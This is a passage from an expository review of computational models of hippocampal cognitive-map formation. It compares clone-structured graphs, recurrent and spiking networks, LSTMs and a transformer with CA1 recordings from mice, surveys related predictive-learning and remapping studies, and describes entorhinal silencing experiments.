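To test whether other good predictors separate the tracks in the same way as the CSCG, Sun and colleagues trained standard recurrent networks to predict the next symbol, using backpropagation through time. These networks had seven input units, seven output units and between 200 and 5,000 hidden units. They were trained on slightly simpler strings than the CSCG, with no brick wall and a single symbol for the dark. The researchers found that this change made no difference to the CSCG.

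Some networks had ReLU hidden units, which pass on positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero, and others had sigmoid hidden units, which map their input to a value between 0 and 1. Both kinds became highly accurate, but their activity on near and far trials remained highly correlated wherever the visible symbol was the same.

An example with two hidden units shows how a network can predict water correctly while its activity stays almost the same on near and far trials. Suppose that, at the symbol for the near reward zone, their activity is (10, 1) on near trials and (10, −1) on far trials. The cosine between these vectors is 99/101, or 0.98, so they are almost identical by the measure used on the mice. A readout that ignores the first unit and gives the second a weight of 5 produces +5 on near trials and −5 on far trials. After the usual conversion to probabilities, the network gives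 water a probability of 0.993 on near trials and 0.007 on far trials. Doubling the weight brings these probabilities closer to 1 and 0, so training can keep reducing the penalty by increasing the readout weight, with little change in the activity. The same is possible with ReLU units, whose activity cannot go below zero. For example, the cosine between (10, 2) and (10, 0) is also 0.98.

The CSCG has no readout weight that could magnify a small difference, because its forecasts are averages of probabilities. It needs orthogonal states because of how it is built, but the task does not require them. Something other than the need to predict must therefore have made the mice's activity on the two tracks orthogonal.

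Sun and colleagues found a likely candidate in competition between units. In a softmax layer, each unit's activity depends on how its input compares with that of all the others, so strong units suppress weak ones. They tried an exponential version,

y_i = exp(u_i) / Σ exp(u_j)

where u_i is the input to unit i, and a version that raises inputs to the eighth power instead. Networks with either one ended up with orthogonal activity on near and far trials, although they learned by the same backpropagation as the ReLU networks.

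For example, two units might receive inputs of (2, 1) on near trials and (1, 2) on far trials. ReLU units leave these values unchanged, so the cosine similarity between near and far activity is 0.8. The exponential softmax turns them into (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), with a cosine of 0.65, and larger weights during training would increase the contrast. Raising the inputs to the eighth power changes the ratio from 2 to 1 to 256 to 1 and lowers the cosine to 0.008, so nearly all the activity is in one unit on near trials and in the other on far trials.

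Softmax networks trained by gradient descent also separate the two tracks, which changed the interpretation of the whole comparison. In the preprint, *Learning produces a hippocampal cognitive map* (Sun, Winnubst and colleagues, 2023), the CSCG and a network with a biologically plausible learning rule separated the tracks, while sequence models trained by gradient descent did not. That contrast could easily be taken as evidence that the brain's learning rule was responsible. The published article therefore gives more weight to the choice of units and training objective.

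### A spiking network with a local rule

Backpropagation needs an explicit measure of error that travels back through the whole network, and few neuroscientists think that synapses can use it in that form. The team's alternative, which they call the Hebbian-RNN, has 100 recurrently connected spiking neurons and 96 input neurons, twelve for each of the eight symbols. A neuron's chance of firing in each millisecond follows the exponential softmax, which stands in for inhibition shared across the circuit. When a neuron fires, each connection onto it changes by

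Δw = 0.1 × (e^(−w) · x − 0.1)

where x is the recent activity of the neuron at the other end. The change depends only on the two connected neurons, as in the rule that Donald Hebb proposed in 1949.

Kappel, Nessler and Maass showed in 2014 why such a rule approximates learning in a hidden Markov model. The weight stops changing, on average, when e^w equals ten times the typical value of x at the moments when the receiving neuron fires. Each weight therefore settles at the logarithm of how active its source usually is just before the neuron fires, which is close to the logarithm of a transition probability. The softmax exponentiates the sum of a neuron's weighted inputs, which amounts to multiplying probabilities, as the forward pass of Baum–Welch does.

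The spiking network also ended with orthogonal activity for near and far trials, though it was given no explicit task. Known biological mechanisms are therefore enough to produce the final map. Sun and colleagues take this as support for the idea that inhibition helps to separate hippocampal maps. They don't claim that Hebbian learning alone produces these maps, since there is good evidence that the hippocampus also has forms of plasticity that rely on feedback.

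### LSTMs and a transformer

The remaining models came from mainstream machine learning. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and discards. LSTMs with 500 to 1,200 hidden units predicted the sequence very well, and their activity on near and far trials stayed highly correlated.

Sun and colleagues trained some of the LSTMs with methods that push their activity to be more brain-like. One variant had a penalty that favours sparse activity, with most units near zero. Another used dropout, which silences random units during training and so makes it unreliable to store the trial type in only a few units. Their preprint reports that neither method led to orthogonal activity. This weakens the suggestion that noise alone explains why CA1 separates the tracks, at least for the amounts of noise they tried.

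Penalizing the correlation between near and far hidden states did make the LSTM separate the tracks while still predicting well, so the LSTM can learn an orthogonal code. But the researchers had built the desired result into the training objective, and the penalty requires labels for near and far trials, which a mouse doesn't get. This variant is best seen as a test of the LSTM's capacity, and it doesn't explain why a hippocampus would arrive at the same code.

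The small transformer had four layers with four attention heads each. A transformer has no recurrence and instead uses a window of earlier symbols. Predicting the symbol after the first 4 requires that 4, the three greys before it and one symbol of the cue, and the team found that windows longer than four symbols were indeed enough. The transformer was accurate, but near and far trials again stayed correlated, with windows of up to 100 symbols.

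That comparison has a weakness that the others lack. A recurrent network must carry the cue through the three greys to have it at the reward zone, but a transformer can attend to the cue directly when it gets there. Sun and colleagues analysed only the transformer's last layer before the output, because this layer may hold the information most relevant to the task. In the grey stretch before the near zone, however, the next symbol is the same on both kinds of trial, so the last layer doesn't need to distinguish them there. Earlier layers might still do so. The finding therefore applies only to the last layer, and all four layers would need to be analysed to tell whether the transformer represents the two tracks separately anywhere.

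### The order as a harder test

The CSCG, the spiking network and both kinds of softmax network all ended with the tracks separated, so their final maps can't be used to choose between them, but the order of separation might be. In the average mouse, the grey stretches separated from one another first, then near and far trials in the part of the track before the far zone, and last near and far trials in the part before the near zone. For each run of each model, the team timed these three separations as they had for the mice, by how long each correlation took to fall to 0.3, and expressed each time as a fraction of the training time.

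Only the CSCG consistently reproduced the order seen in mice. In the spiking and softmax networks, the representations of the stretch before the near zone often separated first, or at the same time as those of the other stretch. Sun and colleagues call the order a stringent constraint on models of the hippocampus. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* already describes the CSCG as closely aligned with neural data on how the hippocampus forms cognitive maps.

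The table gives the number of runs behind each comparison.

| Model | How it learns | Near and far orthogonal at the end | Runs in the final comparison | Runs in the timing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSCG | Baum–Welch | yes | 20 | 18 |
| Spiking network | local Hebbian rule | yes | 10 | 8 |
| Recurrent, exponential softmax | backpropagation | yes | 42 | 15 |
| Recurrent, eighth-power softmax | backpropagation | yes | 47 | 39 |
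| Recurrent, ReLU | backpropagation | no | 10 | none |
| LSTM | backpropagation | no | 10 | none |
| Transformer | backpropagation | no | 10 | none |

The order in which a model separates the stretches of track is a stricter test than its final map, but it is easier to pass than it sounds. Any model that learns the sequence of the corridor will probably separate the four grey stretches early, so the test mostly checks which of two stretches comes next. If each of the four models had chosen between those two at random, there would still be a 15 in 16 chance that at least one matched the mice. The CSCG's order was consistent across runs, so its match was not the luck of a single run, but the order could still have a cause unrelated to the hippocampus.

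#### Water before the wall pattern

Sun and colleagues also trained the CSCG on other versions of the string. In one, the water symbol came before the wall pattern of the reward zone, so the near zone was 6 4 instead of 4 6. In another, a single symbol stood for both water and pattern. The final graph was the same for all four versions they compared, but the order of learning differed. With water first, near and far trials often separated in the part of the track before the near zone earlier than in the part before the far zone, the reverse of the usual order in the mice.

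The number of identical symbols around each grey stretch may explain the order in which the stretches separate. To separate a stretch into near and far versions, a model has to link a difference before it to a difference after it. In the main version of the string, four symbols that are the same on both kinds of trial lie between those differences for each stretch. Before the near zone, the cue (2 or 3) is followed by 1 1 1 4 and then by 6 or 4. Before the far zone, 6 or 4 is followed by 1 1 1 5 and then by 5 or 6. With water first, only three identical symbols remain around the stretch before the near zone, while the stretch before the far zone still has four. This makes the near stretch easier to separate, and it does separate first.

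In the main version, the two gaps are equal, so the count predicts a tie. Some subtler property of the string must push the CSCG towards the mice's order. Sun and colleagues leave a full explanation to future work.

Putting the pattern first is reasonable because a mouse sees the zone before it drinks. But the mouse also sees other things ahead, and its experience of the reward lasts much longer than one symbol because it stops to drink, so nobody can say that 4 6 is a more correct encoding of that experience than 6 4. The match in order therefore supports the CSCG together with one particular encoding, and the same algorithm would often have failed with another. The recurrent networks were trained with the pattern first, and the ranking depends just as much on whether another string would give them the mice's order.

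#### Runs missing from the timing comparison

The timing comparison included all 11 mice and 18 of the 20 CSCG runs, but only 15 of the 42 runs with the exponential softmax. The figure legend that reports these numbers gives no reason for the difference. Most likely, runs were left out when the correlation for a region never fell to 0.3, because there was then no time to report for that region.

If so, 27 of the 42 exponential softmax runs never fully separated the tracks by this standard, which would qualify the statement that such networks do so when fully trained. Excluding these runs could also bias the result. Suppose that when training stops in one run, the stretch before the far zone has fallen below 0.3 but the stretch before the near zone has not. That run is following the mice's order, but the comparison would leave it out. It would also leave out a run stuck halfway through the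 opposite order, so the bias could go in either direction. The two missing CSCG runs can hardly change the CSCG's result, but the exponential softmax result depends on about a third of the runs. An analysis that kept the incomplete runs and recorded which region had separated would show whether the exclusions biased the result.

Another drawback of a fixed threshold is that the order in which regions cross it depends partly on their starting correlations, which varied widely in the mice. A region that starts at 0.5 and loses 0.1 a session reaches a threshold of 0.3 after two sessions, while one that starts at 0.9 and loses 0.2 a session takes three, although it is changing twice as fast. The tests on timing also had no correction for multiple comparisons, unlike the tests on the final correlations.

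### Separating the model from its algorithm

Sun and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the CSCG's advantage: it is trained with Baum–Welch, it separates hidden transitions from observations, and it uses discrete states. These features always occur together in their experiments, so the results don't show which one matters. One way to find out is to keep the clones and change the learning algorithm.

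Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs*, built the tool for this, though for a different purpose. They wanted to train a CSCG on images together with a neural network that turns each image into a symbol, which is hard to do with Baum–Welch. Their version, gradCSCG, keeps the clones and their fixed links to symbols. It computes the probability of the sequence with the forward pass and improves the transitions by gradient descent. On symbolic grid worlds, it recovered the layout of rooms in which many places looked alike, as the original CSCG did. It also recovered the maps of four environments in which every visit to a place showed a new picture of the same handwritten digit.

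Clones can therefore learn a map without Baum–Welch. Nikzad and colleagues trained their model on grids and random walks, not on the two tracks, so their results don't change the ranking of models. Running gradCSCG on the strings above would show how much of the match to the recordings depends on the learning algorithm. If near and far trials again separated first in the stretch before the far zone, the match would be due to the clones, and the recordings would provide little evidence about whether the hippocampus does anything like Baum–Welch. If the order changed, the case for expectation maximisation would be stronger than it is now.

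The opposite experiment trains an ordinary recurrent network to behave like a hidden Markov model and tests whether it develops discrete states. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) found that such networks had no separate resting points for the model's hidden states. Without input, their activity settled to a single point, and with random input it moved around loops, slowing down in places associated with particular outputs. A network can evidently reproduce a state machine's outputs without a separate stable state for each of the machine's states, which fits the behaviour of the ReLU networks and LSTMs on the two tracks.

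Models trained on the original strings could also be tested on the changed corridors from the mouse experiments. When Sun and colleagues lengthened the grey stretches, CA1 activity held its usual state on near trials and skipped ahead on far trials. They leave the models' response to such changes for future research. A CSCG trained only on the normal tracks has not been trained on a fourth grey after the cue, so its response would depend on smoothing, a small constant added to every transition count so that no transition becomes impossible. George and colleagues lengthened one of their own simulated mazes, a rectangular track that the agent circled four times for each reward. The clones that represented particular laps kept doing so, although the model had never trained on the longer track. This is encouraging, but those clones only had to keep count of laps. To match the mice, a CSCG would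 have to hold its state on near trials and skip ahead on far trials.

Sun and colleagues also propose replacing the water with a new sensory cue, to test whether CA1 still separates the tracks without a reward. The models that separated the tracks would presumably do so here too, because water is just another symbol in their input. If the mice's maps stayed merged, a model that learns by prediction alone would be missing something essential, regardless of the order in which its states separated.

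## Other networks compared with hippocampal recordings or mouse behaviour

Sun and colleagues recorded CA1, trained models on the same corridor and compared the two throughout learning. Few other studies do all three. Some teams train a network on a maze of their own design and point out features of the network that physiologists had already found in rats or mice. One team fitted a network to the routes of mice but recorded no neurons. A few others compare a model with CA1 activity, and one of them scores its models against the best result that the noise in the recordings allows.

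### Learning a map by predicting the next view

*Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations* (Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) begins with a card game. The game has 25 places arranged in a lattice, each with its own random set of five cards, so the cards give no clue to which places are neighbours. A small network receives the current cards and a move (north, south, east, west or stay) and has to predict the next cards. The network could memorise all 125 combinations of cards and moves, but after training its hidden activity formed a lattice like that of the places.

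The reason lies in how the network adds up its inputs. Its activity for place s and move a is tanh(w_s + w_a + b), where w_s and w_a are the weights for that place and that move, and b is a constant. Let s′ be the place just north of s. Moving north from s and staying put at s′ both lead to the cards of s′, and in all the team's simulations training gave these two inputs nearly the same activity. If the two are equal, then

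w_s′ − w_s = w_north − w_stay

The right-hand side doesn't depend on s, so a step north shifts the activity (before the tanh) by the same amount from every place, which produces a lattice. The task doesn't require this, because a readout could turn two different patterns into the same prediction, but networks trained this way tend to merge situations that call for the same prediction.

That tendency may help explain why Sun and colleagues' standard recurrent networks represented the two corridors so similarly. In the grey stretches, the next symbol is the same on near and far trials, so training pushes the networks to merge their representations of the two trial types and only weakly pushes them to keep those representations separate.

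Recanatesi and colleagues then used a square arena with randomly coloured walls. The agent's five sensors covered a 90-degree field and measured the colour and distance of the wall. A recurrent network learned to predict the next reading from the current one and the agent's movement. Its units became tuned to places in the arena, but they did not when the team trained the same network to reproduce the current reading.

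The study compared 50 networks of each kind. In the predictive ones, the agent's position became easy to read linearly from the first few principal components, as measured by CCA. The participation ratio rose during training while the intrinsic dimension stayed level or fell, so the activity spread into more directions but remained close to a low-dimensional surface. In one large network, the participation ratio ended up about 3.5 times the intrinsic dimension. The main evidence is the contrast between the two kinds of network, and hippocampal data appear only in the supplement. However, the growing gap between the two dimensions is a specific prediction that recordings from mice learning a new maze, like those of the MIT team, could test.

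Daniel Levenstein and colleagues applied the same principle to replay in a 2024 preprint, *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay*. Levenstein's seminar abstract for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, describes networks that repeatedly predict a whole sequence of future observations. These networks learned a map quickly, and their activity swept ahead of the agent's position. Hippocampal activity in running rodents similarly sweeps ahead of the animal within each cycle of theta, a rhythm of roughly eight cycles a second.

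Without any input, such networks generated sequences resembling replay, some close to routes the agent had taken and others less so. According to a related abstract on the seminar site World Wide, the networks could do this only once their activity formed a continuous manifold. This is more informative than finding a manifold in a recording, because it links the shape of the activity to what the network can or can't do. The comparison with the hippocampus is looser, because it is based on sweeps and replays that look similar.

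*Predictive sequence learning in the hippocampal formation* (2024) tests a model of the hippocampus against mouse recordings. In the model, CA3 is a recurrent network that learns to predict its next input, and CA1 compares that prediction with the signal arriving directly from the entorhinal cortex. If this is right, CA3 activity should anticipate its input. The timing of spikes recorded simultaneously in the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1 of mice supported this.

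In this model, CA1 cells signal prediction errors, so place cells appear quickly in a new place and then slowly fade. This does not fit easily with the two-track recordings, where CA1 still had distinct activity along most of the corridor after the mice had mastered it. The fading might take longer than the roughly nine sessions of training, or CA1 might also carry information other than prediction errors.

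### Adding reward

Mice in a maze usually seek rewards, unlike a network trained only to predict. Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, trained an LSTM with 380 units to do both. The maze was a T whose arms led back to the start, and a tone halfway up the stem indicated which arm would have rewards. At first the network was led around the maze and only predicted the colours of the walls. It then continued to predict them while also learning by Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each possible move will bring.

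Prediction made the task easier to learn. Q-learning alone, without the first stage, needed more than twice as many runs through the maze to reach perfect performance. A network with both goals but no first stage needed about three times as many.

Jude and Hennig then stopped the agent at the top of the stem and kept feeding the network the same view. They used a decoder trained to infer location from the network's activity, and the decoded position kept moving. After training on prediction alone, the decoded position moved down the arm that the tone had indicated. After reward training, it moved down that arm, jumped to the other one, and later returned to the first. Johnson and Redish reported in 2007 that CA3 activity sweeps ahead along the possible paths when rats pause at a choice point.

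Networks trained by Q-learning alone showed no sweeps, even when they had first learned to predict the walls, which supports the link between sweeps and the training objective. But rats stop on their own, apparently to consider the options, whereas the experimenters halted the agent in a situation it had not met in training. The network also did not need the sweeps to choose, because it estimated reward directly from its current activity. The sweeps could be how a network that has learned two loops behaves when its input stops changing.

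Another of the parallels is weaker than it looks. Earlier work had found that more CA1 cells in rats distinguished the phase of a task than the direction of the coming turn. For the network, Jude and Hennig computed

D = (F_cue − F_choice) / (F_cue + F_choice)

where F_cue and F_choice are a unit's average activity at the cue point and at the choice point. A unit with activity of 9 at the first and 1 at the second scores 0.8. But the two points are five steps apart, so an ordinary place cell with a field at either one would also score close to 1 or −1. The index can't distinguish a preference for a phase of the task from a preference for a place.

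In the two-track comparison, LSTMs had failed to separate near from far trials. A type of network can evidently reproduce one well-known feature of the hippocampus and miss another, which is a good reason not to rely on a single similarity.

Ian Cone and Claudia Clopath took a more biological approach to reward in *Latent representations in hippocampal network model co-evolve with behavioral exploration of task structure* (2024). They combined reinforcement learning with plasticity driven by plateau potentials, long-lasting electrical events in a neuron's dendrites that can give a CA1 cell a new place field within a few runs. In their model, splitter cells and the agent's behaviour develop together. When the agent behaves differently on two kinds of trial, it has different experiences, which change the cells that guide its next choices.

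None of the two-track models can do this, because their input is a fixed string. In the mice, licking and CA1 activity changed over the same sessions, and either could have driven the other. A model with this loop predicts how licking and CA1 activity should depend on each other, and the two-track data include both, so the prediction could be checked in each mouse.

### A model trained on the routes of mice

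In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) mainly study how behaviour affects what a network learns. They used the layout of a labyrinth that Rosenberg and colleagues built for mice in 2021, in which the path forks six times and thirsty mice can find water at one of the 64 ends. The forks and ends together make 127 nodes.

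The network receives the current node and an intended move, and predicts the next node and the chance of water there. Before the move, it uses the node, the move and a 64-unit memory of the route to produce a list of 16 numbers describing the transition it expects. After the move, a second part of the network computes another such list from the node the agent actually reached. Training reduces the difference between the two lists and improves the predictions decoded from them.

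An agent controlled by this network learned from its own exploration of the maze. While exploring, it favoured the moves it expected to reduce its uncertainty most. At each exploratory step, it switched to seeking water with probability p, and after finding water it had to explore for at least seven steps. Agents with p = 0 learned the maze best. Those with p between about 0.025 and 0.05 found water fastest, while agents with higher p took longer because they were following an incomplete map.

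#### Three measures of geometry

The team took the 16 numbers that the network produced before each move and split the agent's route into stretches that led steadily inward or outward. They then measured three things in the full 16-dimensional space.

- **Depth alignment** is the rank correlation between a stretch's depth in the maze and its position along the first principal component, ignoring the sign. If four nodes at depths 1, 2, 3 and 4 have positions 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, two neighbours are out of order and the score is 0.8.
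- **Transition consistency** is the share of a state's nearest neighbours that belong to moves in the same direction, inward or outward. It is 1 if the two directions occupy separate regions, and about 0.5 if they are equally common and thoroughly mixed.
- **Tortuosity** is the length of the path through the state space divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) has length 2 and a straight-line distance of 1.41, so its tortuosity is 1.41. A straight path scores 1.

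Agents that explored more did better on all three measures, averaged over 30 runs. Training never rewarded good geometry, so the difference came from the routes the agents took.

#### Geometry without neurons

Shilova and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the same network on each mouse's recorded route from the labyrinth experiment. They measured how widely each mouse had roamed by its visitation entropy. This is the entropy that Sun and colleagues computed for single cells, applied to the share of visits to each node and divided by its maximum, log 127, so a mouse that visited every node equally often would score 1. The networks trained on wide-ranging mice had better depth alignment, better transition consistency and lower tortuosity. The network trained on mouse B5 produced a branching picture like that of an exploring agent, while the network trained on C8, which kept returning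 to the water, produced a more compact one.

This comparison used no neural recordings. The "mouse geometry" is the geometry of 16 numbers inside a network that learned from a mouse's route. Two mice that took identical routes would therefore have the same geometry, apart from random variation in training, even if their hippocampal activity differed. The result shows what a learner of this kind could extract from each animal's experience. Shilova and colleagues present it as a prediction that more exploratory mice will have better organised neural activity, and they note that the link in mice is only an association.

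The network also has an easier problem than the mouse. It receives the identity of each node, so it never has to tell two similar junctions apart. Because the current node and the move also determine the next node, the network can predict perfectly without remembering anything. A neural test would need CA1 recordings from mice that differ widely in how much they explore, with every mouse scored on the same parts of the maze. Otherwise, the map of a mouse that mostly ran to the water would be judged on little more than that one path.

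### A similar curve in networks and rats

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, compared networks with hippocampal recordings by how one number changes during learning. The number, Ψ, measures whether a summary of a population predicts its own future better than the separate neurons do:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ I(Y_i,t; V_t+1)

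Here V is the summary, Y_i is the activity of neuron i, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose V is 0 or 1 with equal probability and keeps its value from one moment to the next, so it carries one bit about its own future. If ten neurons each copy V, each carries the same bit, and Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. If V is instead 1 when two neurons agree and 0 when they differ, and each neuron is equally likely to be on or off, neither neuron alone helps to predict V, and Ψ is 1 − 0 = 1.

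The networks learned to predict the next step of a ten-dimensional signal, not to navigate a maze. The signal was generated from simple three-dimensional systems such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. It passed through 500 units with fixed random connections and then through a narrow trainable layer. Networks with this layer also worked on rotated versions of their training data and on systems they had not been trained on, whereas networks without it fitted the training data but failed on both. During training, Ψ fell and then rose again, while the prediction error kept falling.

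Rajpal and Goodman also used existing recordings from CA1 and the prefrontal cortex of eight rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze. For each of eight sessions, they fitted a small linear network to predict the rat's next position and velocity from the neurons' firing rates, and computed Ψ from the network's narrow layer. Again Ψ fell and then rose, and it reached its minimum before the network's prediction error did.

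Similar curves on such different tasks are suggestive, but many things that change over eight sessions could produce a dip. The rats' decoding error also rose in the last sessions, whereas the networks' prediction error never did. The prefrontal cortex gave the same result as CA1, so the pattern is not specific to the hippocampus. Ψ also depends on the number of recorded neurons. In the example above, twenty neurons copying V instead of ten would lower Ψ from −9 to −19 with no change in what the population encodes. A fall between sessions is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of recorded neurons stays the same.

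### Scoring models on ten shapes of box

Lee, Keinath and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying representational structure in CA1 to benchmark theoretical models of cognitive mapping*, recorded CA1 activity and then tested which models could predict it. They studied remapping, the change in where place cells fire when the surroundings change. Seven mice explored a box 75 centimetres square. The researchers treated it as a grid of nine squares and walled off different squares to make ten shapes, including a cross and a T. Each mouse explored the shapes in a random order over several days and repeated that order up to three times. The researchers recorded 5,413 CA1 cells with miniscopes.

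For each mouse, the team correlated the activity maps of every grid square with those of every other, within and between shapes, to produce a table of similarities, as in RSA. They compared tables using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of entries that two tables rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If two tables rank eight pairs out of ten in the same order and the other two in opposite orders, tau is 0.6.

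The mice's tables were much more alike than expected by chance, and they grew more alike with each repetition. This agreement depended on having hundreds of cells. The team could not identify individual mice from their tables, which suggests the remaining differences between animals were mostly noise.

A model can then be scored on a table of its own. Lee and colleagues began with three simple rules, under which two places should have similar activity if they are close together, if they have walls on the same sides, or if the mouse moves through them in similar ways. All three predicted the CA1 data to some extent, and the wall rule did best, reaching the noise ceiling.

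They next simulated how populations of neurons would fire along the mice's actual paths. Some models built place cells from grid cells, entorhinal neurons that fire at regularly spaced points across a floor. Others built them from boundary vector cells, which fire when there is a wall at a certain distance in a certain direction. Only the boundary vector cell models came within the noise ceiling.

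Two of the models also learned from the mouse's behaviour which places tend to follow which. This made little difference to the scores; the type of input cell mattered much more. Shilova and colleagues found that routes determine geometry, but their mice explored a labyrinth with 64 dead ends. An open box is easy to cover thoroughly, so the mice's experience of it probably differed less.

Lee and colleagues also varied how sharply the winning model's boundary cells were tuned and how their preferred distances were spread, and only some settings reached the ceiling. These settings were identified using the same recordings that the model had to predict, so testing the model on a new set of shapes would be a useful check.

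The models based on absolute position failed mainly on comparisons between different parts of the same shape, because many cells fired in several places with similar walls. In the two-track task, CA1 activity came to differ between stretches of corridor that looked the same. The mice in the box had no rule to learn, so they perhaps had less reason to distinguish similar corners, although the two settings differ in many other ways.

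The benchmark covers the effects of walls on familiar places, but not cues the animal has to remember. Its models are not trained networks. Lee and colleagues chose the cell types in advance, and most of the models involve no learning.

### A hexagonal pattern sought in the same mice

Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, took a prediction from a trained network and looked for it in the recordings of Lee and colleagues. The network is trained on path integration, keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. It receives its velocity and a label for the room, but no information about its starting position.

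The readout has no trainable weights. Each output unit gets a centre, the average location weighted by how active the unit was there, and the network's estimate of position is the average of the centres weighted by current activity:

x̂ = Σ p_i μ_i / Σ p_i

where p_i is the activity of unit i and μ_i its centre. If two units with centres at 10 and 20 centimetres have activity 3 and 1, the estimate is 12.5 centimetres.

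The network was trained in six differently shaped rooms, and its output units came to resemble place cells and remapped between rooms. The recurrent units feeding them mostly fired along walls, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that boundary signals best predict CA1 activity. These responses developed without anyone specifying the cell types.

In comments published with Pettersen and colleagues' paper, a reviewer offered a simpler explanation: a solution based on walls was bound to appear because walls are this network's only source of information about its absolute position. The team replied that the centres are computed afresh for each path, so the network could have reached a different solution each time, yet it settled on a fixed arrangement in each room.

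In that arrangement, the centres of the place fields clustered at the points of a roughly hexagonal lattice, most clearly in large square rooms. Nobody had built in this pattern or reported it in animals. Pettersen and colleagues looked for it in the mouse data with Ripley's H, which compares the number of points within a given distance of each other with the number expected if they were scattered at random. In one example mouse, the centres were more clustered than random ones at distances up to 5 centimetres and from about 7 to 17 centimetres, and a smoothed map of them looked somewhat hexagonal. Other mice also showed clustering, but most had no clear spatial pattern. The team calls the evidence preliminary, and the reviewer wrote that it "doesn't robustly support the modelling results".

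Ripley's H is also not a specific test of the six-fold lattice that the network predicts, because it detects clustering of any kind. The mouse's place fields were concentrated near the walls, which would raise H even without a lattice. The maps used squares 5 centimetres wide, so clustering at shorter distances only means that several cells peaked in the same square. A stricter test would compare the real place-field centres with random ones that have the same preference for walls, and would measure six-fold symmetry directly.

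### How easily a wrong model could pass

The table lists the result that would have counted against each model or claim.

| Work | Compared with | Measure | Result that would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jude and Hennig | published findings in rats | similar sweeps and selectivity | no sweep along the arms |
| Recanatesi and colleagues | networks that reproduce their input | CCA, two kinds of dimension | no difference between the networks |
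| Shilova and colleagues | the same model trained on mouse routes | depth alignment, consistency, tortuosity | no link between roaming and geometry |
| Rajpal and Goodman | decoders fitted to rat recordings | change in Ψ over sessions | no dip in the rats |
| *Predictive sequence learning in the hippocampal formation* | spikes in three areas of the mouse hippocampus | timing of spikes between areas | CA3 not running ahead |
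| Pettersen and colleagues | place-field centres in mice | Ripley's H | centres as scattered as random ones |
| Lee and colleagues | CA1 maps in ten shapes of box | Kendall's tau against a noise ceiling | a score below the ceiling or below a rival's |

Researchers who compare a network with published findings can choose which findings to show, and a network that fails to produce sweeps may still produce drifting place fields or splitter cells. A prediction made before looking at the data is harder to satisfy, as the hexagonal lattice shows, but its value depends on having a statistic that responds only to the predicted pattern. Lee and colleagues' benchmark leaves the least room for choice because it compares every model with the same table of similarities.

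Pettersen and colleagues' network could be evaluated on that test, but it might well do poorly. When the team added a wall to a familiar room, the network's place units did not develop the second field that real place cells often do, probably because the network has no way to detect a new wall. Lee and colleagues made their ten shapes by adding walls, so the network would need some way to detect them before it could perform comparably to the boundary models.

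## Experiments that intervene on the brain or the network

Two models of CA1 could match the recordings equally well even if one builds separate codes for near and far trials through its own connections and the other receives them from an upstream area. Similarity scores would not distinguish the two models, but switching off the upstream input would, because only the model that builds its own codes would keep them. Interventions can also show whether an animal relies on a representation, which cannot be determined with a decoder.

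A matched test would make the same change in the mouse and in the model, and record the model's prediction before anyone sees the mouse's data, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit. The interventions described so far changed only the mouse or only the model. Sun and colleagues stretched the corridor for their mice but not for their models. Their penalty on correlated states in an LSTM has no equivalent in a mouse, and a standard network has no equivalent of the MIT team's sleep deprivation.

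### Silencing an input while the map forms

When mice learn where a reward is, CA1 develops extra place cells near it. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, Christine Grienberger and Jeffrey Magee tested whether this over-representation depends on layer 3 of the entorhinal cortex, which projects directly to CA1. Head-fixed mice ran on a 180-centimetre belt. At first the belt was blank, sugar water arrived at a different place on each lap, and place fields covered the belt evenly. The experimenters then added visual and tactile cues and fixed the reward in one place. Within that session, the density of place cells near the reward more than doubled.

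The intervention used optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein and then control them with a laser. Here a virus delivered a silencing protein only to layer 3 cells that project to the imaged part of CA1, and the laser came on whenever the mouse was within 18 centimetres of the reward. The over-representation largely failed to develop in the eight mice treated this way, but it did develop in six control mice, which received the same light but had a harmless fluorescent protein instead. The statistical test compared place cells pooled across mice, so its P value (about 10⁻¹⁸) overstates the certainty that 14 animals can give.

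Licking and running did not change, so differences in behavior near the reward cannot explain the change in place cells. But because behavior did not change, the experiment also provides no evidence that the mice needed the extra place cells. The laser affected only some of the layer 3 cells on one side of the brain, so the rest of the hippocampus could have compensated.

Grienberger and Magee also imaged the layer 3 axons where they enter CA1. Only 19% of 792 axons fired at a consistent place from lap to lap, and the axons' preferred places were spread evenly along the belt. Grienberger and Magee simulated axons that turned on and off at random, and gave each simulated CA1 cell 100 of these inputs and a threshold. Because the mice spent about twice as long near the reward as elsewhere, the model predicted twice as many new place cells there, but the real increase was about threefold. The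 model came closer when its axons were tuned more sharply near the reward, as the real axons were.

They then used the model to predict where place cells would form on another belt, which was blank except for a flash of light 50 centimetres before the reward. Four times as many axons now had their peak activity near the flash. From this input, the model predicted more place cells at the flash than at the reward, and imaging of CA1 in nine mice confirmed it. Silencing layer 3 around the flash eliminated the extra place cells there. The prediction was tested on new data, but the model had already received the axons' activity on that belt. The model also had not learned a task, so it could not show whether a trained network would develop the same map.

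### A plasticity rule that spans seconds

The layer 3 input seems to act through behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP). Strong input to a CA1 cell's outermost branches can trigger a plateau potential, the event that drives plasticity in Cone and Clopath's model. The plateau changes the strength of the cell's connections from CA3 cells that were active within several seconds of it, and this change is often large enough to create a place field in a single lap.

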